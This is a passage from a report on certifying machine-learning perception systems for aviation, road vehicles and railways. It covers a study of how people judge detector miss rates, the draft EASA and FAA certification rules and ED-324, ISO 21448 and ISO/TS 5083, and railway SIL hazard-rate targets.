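| 1 | missed people in plain sight | 53.9 |
| 1 | missed hard-to-see people on the tracks, less than 40 metres away | 36.3 |
| 1 | missed hard-to-see people off the tracks, more than 80 metres away | 81.9 |
| 2 | missed people who were hard to see | 65.3 |
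| 2 | marked an object as a person | 78.8 |

Position had the largest effect, although the participants knew that the system could not take it into account. Müller concludes that people may evaluate more than the assigned task, and that safety audits should allow for this. Still, the participants were right that position matters to how much error is acceptable. A person far from the tracks is in little danger, so a miss rate that gives this person the same weight as someone lying in front of the train measures the hazard poorly.

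Other ratings are harder to defend, and they show that intuition is a poor guide to clustered errors. The participants gave lower ratings when the system missed a person in three images instead of two, but missing the person in all ten lowered the ratings no further. If a train combines successive images, three missed images may only delay the alarm, while ten may prevent it.

The participants came from a university's volunteer pool, and none was at risk from a train. They also rated single sequences, so the study does not show what miss rate the public would accept.

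### Aviation rules still in draft

Pai explains that the existing guidelines for conventional aircraft software deliberately set no permitted failure probability and rely on a rigorous development process to find and correct mistakes. Numerical limits apply only to hardware. Software certification therefore has no established role for a measured miss rate, and regulators are still deciding what that role should be.

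*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work for aircraft or equipment manufacturers, compares the European and American approaches. EASA began with general guidance, which requires measurable limits on how much worse a model performs on new data. Applicants can support these limits with tests and theory, though for neural networks most of the evidence will have to come from fresh test data.

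The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual projects. It expects applicants to state a model's expected error and a level of confidence, and to show that the deployed system meets these requirements. This is close to the statistical certificate that a test on independent samples provides. One early project was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins chose it because the pilot makes the decision and a failure would be minor. The FAA and Collins agreed on a way to show compliance, but the network got no concessions for being only one component of a larger system.

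For now, EASA excludes machine learning from components at levels A and B, the two most critical. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to limited operating experience and a lack of accepted methods. The boundary also roughly matches what direct testing can achieve, since a fleet could complete the 300,000 hours needed for level C but could hardly complete the 30 million needed for level B.

ED-324/ARP6983, the industry standard meant to bring the two approaches together, has not yet been published. EUROCAE, its European publisher, opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The target for publication was June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), but the working group's page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information to follow in mid-2027 (EUROCAE, *WG-114*).

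The first edition will cover only levels C and D, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The trade publication The Air Current reports that the edition will also be limited to models that learn from labelled examples and do not change once in use. It would cover the airport-sign warning but not a classifier whose failure could be catastrophic.

EASA's rules are also unfinished. Its first proposal, from November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to comments on it, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to operations in which no human may be present. In the US, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning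 in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Road and rail

The road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, already makes firm use of statistical evidence. A manufacturer turns the permitted rate of harm into a pass-or-fail test and continues to monitor the vehicles after release. The manufacturer must also show that the test covers the relevant situations, so distance driven is not enough by itself.

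The difficulty is greatest for cars that leave less to the driver. If manufacturers derived the test distance for these cars in the same way as for driver assistance, it would be too long to drive. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, suggested that cars which drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over need about as much road testing as current assistance systems. That much testing is practical, but it supports only the same upper limit on the failure rate as it does for assistance systems. If the more automated car has to be 100 times safer, other evidence has to make up the difference.

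Railway standards assign each function a safety integrity level, or SIL, with a tolerable hazard rate.

| Level | Tolerable hazard rate per hour | Equivalent to one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

On the Copenhagen Metro, door control is SIL 3, while speed control and the interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, are SIL 4. The freight train's target of 10⁻⁷ lies on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

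In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) report that railways currently use AI only for functions that are not critical to safety, such as predicting when track equipment will need maintenance. They all work for the train manufacturer Alstom, which would benefit from wider use, so the admission is credible. They argue that the usual accuracy of 80% to 99% is too low to meet the tolerable hazard rates. Converting accuracy into failures per hour supports their conclusion. A single detector that misses 1% of obstacles and encounters two a day has a hazard rate of 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, 83 times the maximum for SIL 1.

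They also say that an obstacle on the track leaves "no room for errors". Taken literally, this would rule out every detector and every human driver, and even SIL 4 permits a failure rate above zero. More usefully, they note that existing standards do not tell a manufacturer how to show that a learned component meets its required SIL. An interim technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, offers guidance, and a more detailed specification is still in preparation.

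To close the gap, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues recommend work on robustness, explainability and the operational design domain, a precise description of the conditions in which a system may work. Defining this domain would help statistical certification most directly, because it specifies which inputs testers must sample and when a certificate no longer applies. Work on robustness and explainability can reveal faults but does not provide a miss rate.

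They believe the only safe source of trustworthy explanations at present is simple models that people can read directly, such as decision trees. Choosing these models can reduce accuracy, as it did with the decision trees in the NSC tests.
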